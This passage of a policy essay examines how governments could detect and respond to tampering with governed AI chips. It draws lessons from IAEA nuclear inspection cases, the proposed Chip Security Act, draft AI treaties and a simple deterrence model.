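No inspecting body has yet made a tampering finding, meaning a formal conclusion that someone altered or defeated the protective features of governed AI chips. No treaty covers these chips, and the main American bill about them was still before Congress in November 2026. Researchers have published many ways to detect violations, but few proposals set out what governments should do after detecting one. The nuclear cases suggest this gap is serious, although chips differ from uranium in ways that limit the comparison.

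### How a finding might arise

Suppose that the owner of a data centre has declared 10,000 governed chips to an international inspectorate. Inspectors arrive and notice one of these problems:

- Someone has broken the seal on a cabinet of servers.
- Several chips fail a cryptographic check. Each chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software that controls it, and these statements do not match the inspectors' records.
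- Forty chips on the inventory are missing.

All three can have innocent explanations. A technician may have opened the cabinet to replace a fan, a software update may have failed, or the owner may have sent faulty chips back to the manufacturer. The IAEA would call such problems anomalies. Inspectors would question the operator, read the maintenance logs and test the chips, and would consider a tampering finding only if the explanations did not fit the evidence.

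Missing chips are already a practical problem. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the allegation that non-working replicas stood in for the missing servers during an inspection. American officials can fine or prosecute companies and individuals for such smuggling, including foreign resellers. But a manufacturer is liable for what resellers do with its chips only if it knew they meant to divert them.

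A week after the indictment, a House committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The bill would require exporters to be able to verify where advanced chips are, through inspections, company statements or location signals. With location signals, a trusted server times how long a chip takes to reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

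Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version provides for "periodic" inspections, which an owner might predict, and gives officials up to a year to impose the requirements. The first objection is a good one, since even surprise visits in Iraq in 1991 gave crews time to drive equipment out of the back gate. On 18 November Congress was still negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act.

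### What the proposals say should follow

As introduced, the Chip Security Act would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The reports would go to a government that can punish companies, but they would not settle how to respond if another government had ordered the tampering.

Much of the research leaves this question out. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides an AI agreement into its rules, the institutions that penalise violations and the technical mechanisms, and studies only the mechanisms. Of the eight proposals it compares, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site at another government's request. Avellar and Grunewald also present their ten methods as ways to detect violations, to be followed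 by investigation and enforcement under American export law.

Some engineers would build the response into the hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, includes enforcement among the functions of 20 hardware mechanisms, alongside monitoring and verification. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could enforce agreed rules on the chip's use. The second processor could stop a prohibited use before it began, but if someone defeated the enclosure, governments would again have to decide how to respond.

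Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, go further and suggest a series of steps for ambiguous evidence:

1. Ask the state to clarify.
2. Investigate the suspect site or organisation more closely.
3. Use more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows.
4. In extreme cases, demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.
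5. Apply part of a penalty, or apply it with some probability, so that a state cannot profit from a string of ambiguous violations.

The early steps resemble how the IAEA handles an anomaly. The third step requires the state's cooperation, which North Korea and Syria refused. The list does not specify who would enforce a pause if the state also rejected it.

The most complete answer is a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give governments days to take steps that took months or years in the nuclear cases.

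| Stage | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| One state complains about another | The accused state acknowledges this within 36 hours and explains within 5 days |
| Challenge inspection | The Executive Council must agree by consensus; the state then has 24 hours to grant access |
| The Council determines that there was a violation | It can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions" |
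| Protective actions | A state may sabotage, seize or bomb facilities as a last resort, and the Council reviews this afterwards |

The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft's short deadlines are meant to persuade governments to wait for a ruling. But if the Council were deadlocked, a worried government would find it legally easier to bomb the other's data centres than to inspect them, because an attack wouldn't need the Council's approval. The threat of air strikes would also give a state the same reason Iran had to hide its equipment from inspectors.

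### When better detection adds little

Iklé's condition, as this account has used it so far, assumes that a response always follows detection. The nuclear record suggests adding the chance that it does. If *r* is that chance, and *p*, *C* and *G* are again the chance of detection, the cost of the response and the gain from cheating, a government is deterred only when

*p* × *r* × *C* > *G*.

The numbers below are purely illustrative. They assume that cheating is worth 20 and that a full response would cost the violator 100.

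| Chance of detection | Chance of a response | Expected cost | Does it exceed 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5 | No |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | No |
| 100% | 10% | 10 | No |
| 50% | 50% | 25 | Yes |

With a 10 per cent chance of a response, even perfect inspection would not deter this government. More generally, inspection alone is never enough if *r* is smaller than *G* ÷ *C*, which is 20 per cent here. In the table's first row, raising the chance of a response by one percentage point adds five times as much deterrence as raising the chance of detection by one point.

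Findings of non-compliance have often had a low chance of drawing a response. The Security Council has imposed new sanctions within a year of a report from the IAEA's Board only once, on Iran in 2006. Governments acting alone raise the overall chance of a response, but they choose which countries to act against.

The model treats *p* and *r* as independent, but they may not be. Clear evidence makes inaction harder to defend, so better inspection could raise both. If it raised detection from 50 to 90 per cent and the chance of a response from 10 to 30 per cent, the expected penalty would be 27, enough to deter. The nuclear cases support this argument only modestly. In 1993 the evidence against North Korea persuaded 28 members of the Board, but the Council imposed no penalty.

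Prosecutors can pursue a company without a vote in the Security Council, so a company's chances of being punished differ from a government's. Enforcement against companies is more often limited by staff and money. Avellar and Grunewald think the export control agency would remain short of resources even if it received the $450 million requested for 2027.

### How chips differ from uranium

| | Nuclear material | Governed AI chips |
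|---|---|---|
| Fault or intent | Undeclared enriched uranium has few innocent explanations | Failed checks and missing parts have many |
| Who judges | IAEA staff report and 35 governments decide | No international body exists |
| Speed | A bomb programme usually takes years | AI capabilities can double within months |
| Foreign supply | North Korea and Iran learned to make their own material | A few companies make the most advanced chips |
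| Veto | It has protected the permanent members' partners | It could protect the main AI powers themselves |

Intent is harder to establish when inspectors monitor many chips. Suppose inspectors monitor 100,000 chips and one in a thousand fails its check each month for innocent reasons. They would see about 100 failures a month, give or take 10. If someone altered 50 chips, the total would rise to about 150. Inspectors would know something had changed, but a bad software update could produce the same jump. To find the cause, they would have to examine the chips, and the owner might refuse because the chips held commercial or military secrets.

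The evidence may also be harder to trust. Several laboratories can analyse the same uranium sample, but a cryptographic check depends on keys and software that usually come from the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with relying on features inside the chip. China would have reason to doubt a finding based on an American company's records, much as Syria's defenders doubted American photographs.

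The biggest difference from the nuclear cases is probably the speed of AI progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the length of task AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by about a quarter in five weeks, the time it took to start removing Libya's equipment. It grows fifteenfold in fourteen months, the time from the first evidence against Iran to its first suspension of enrichment. Over the three years that the Board took to make its finding on Syria, it would grow a thousandfold. Nobody can be confident that the trend will last that long, but AI technology would be very different by the time a process as slow as the Syrian one produced a finding.

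Delay also makes each hidden chip more useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could then train a model that would have needed 3,000 chips a year earlier. A late response might also fail to undo the gain. Inspectors flew the enriched uranium out of Iraq, but a trained AI model is a computer file that a violator could copy and keep after surrendering every chip.

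The chip case looks more promising on foreign supply. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the specialised memory and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the states hosting this industry could require location checks and networking limits before selling the latest chips. Suppliers could also respond to a finding by withholding new chips, though Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

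Chips that buyers already have are harder to govern. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The owners of some of the rest are known only roughly, and at least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner. An inspectorate would therefore start with a first declaration that it could not fully check, as the IAEA did in North Korea in 1992.

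The nuclear record offers the least guidance on the veto, because all seven findings concerned countries without a permanent seat on the Security Council. The United States and China lead in AI, so an agreement on chips would have to cover them. Neither is likely to accept a process that could punish it against its will, so a finding against either would have to work mainly by changing what the other did.

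### Lessons for the design of a response

The people who establish what happened to a chip should not also decide the punishment. The IAEA already divides these tasks, but Iran exploited the cautious wording of the agency's staff. A chip inspectorate could therefore report in standard wording how many chips failed which checks, how the operator explained the failures and whether tests supported that explanation. A council of governments would then decide how to respond.

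The weakness of this arrangement is that it lets politicians stall, as the Board did for fifteen months with its second finding on Iran. A deadline for the council's vote would help, and so would publishing the technical report, though the data centre's owner would want parts of it kept secret. Even then the facts might stay in dispute, because the draft treaty gives all inspection data to the United States and China for their own analysis, and the two could interpret the same logs differently.

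Governments should also agree on what counts as serious tampering before they know whose ally will be accused. The lack of a definition of non-compliance made it easier for the IAEA's Board to treat South Korea and Iran differently. The possible thresholds for chips differ widely. The draft treaty would ban unmonitored clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, while Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips running for months.

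With any fixed threshold, cheats would know how much they can get away with, and faster algorithms would soon make the threshold too generous. Governments could reduce both problems by revising it every year and adding up small violations by the same owner. They could also treat a refusal to admit inspectors as serious in itself. The Board already has the power to do this, and doing so avoids the question of intent, because refusing inspectors is a deliberate choice.

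Some measures should start without a vote, as the sanctions on Iran did under snapback and as Goldschmidt proposed for the IAEA's findings. A tampering finding could automatically trigger more inspections and a pause at the affected cluster. Both would continue unless the council voted to end them.

The risk is that a false alarm would shut down an innocent company. For a short pause this may be tolerable. At $2 an hour for each chip, the rental price Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, switching off 10,000 chips for five days would cost

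10,000 × 24 × 5 × $2 = $2.4 million.

That leaves out the harm to customers, which could be much larger if a hospital or a bank relied on the cluster. The loss is still small enough for an international fund to repay if the suspicion proved wrong. Large penalties are poorly suited to automatic rules because one faulty batch of chips could trigger them. Even if automatic, they would depend on governments to enforce them, as snapback did.

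A violator also needs to be told how to regain good standing, as Libya was in 2003 and Iraq was not after 1997. A chip agreement could list the steps in advance. The owner would account for every chip, replace the altered ones and accept extra inspections for, say, two years. The restrictions would then lapse unless the council renewed them. The draft treaty requires a state that takes protective actions to say what would end them, but it has no such requirement for sanctions.

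Publishing the steps for returning to compliance also shows governments the penalty for cheating before they start. A government might accept two years of extra inspections in exchange for a powerful model, especially if it could keep the model. The agreement could require it to hand over or delete anything it trained on the altered chips, but inspectors could never be sure that no copy survived, as they found in Iraq with weapon designs and other documents. The steps would therefore have to include long monitoring of how the violator used its remaining chips, though this would not remove all doubt.

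Finally, the agreement must cover states that leave. The draft treaty requires twelve months' notice, compared with three in the NPT. During that time, the departing state must remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. It would still be subject to protective actions after it leaves. Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, though Baker and colleagues would want several parties to approve any such shutdown.

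Terms this strict could keep countries from joining. They also depend on the cooperation of a government that has just decided its supreme interests require it to leave. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are challenging in practice. If the departing state makes chips or chipmaking equipment, the remaining members also lose a supplier. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it is difficult to make shared export controls robust against a country that later decides to break the agreement.

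A more modest rule would be easier to accept. A state that leaves while a tampering complaint is open would have to let inspectors finish investigating it, and to return any governed chips it had received on condition of membership. The state might refuse, but that would be a clear violation while the other members were still paying attention.
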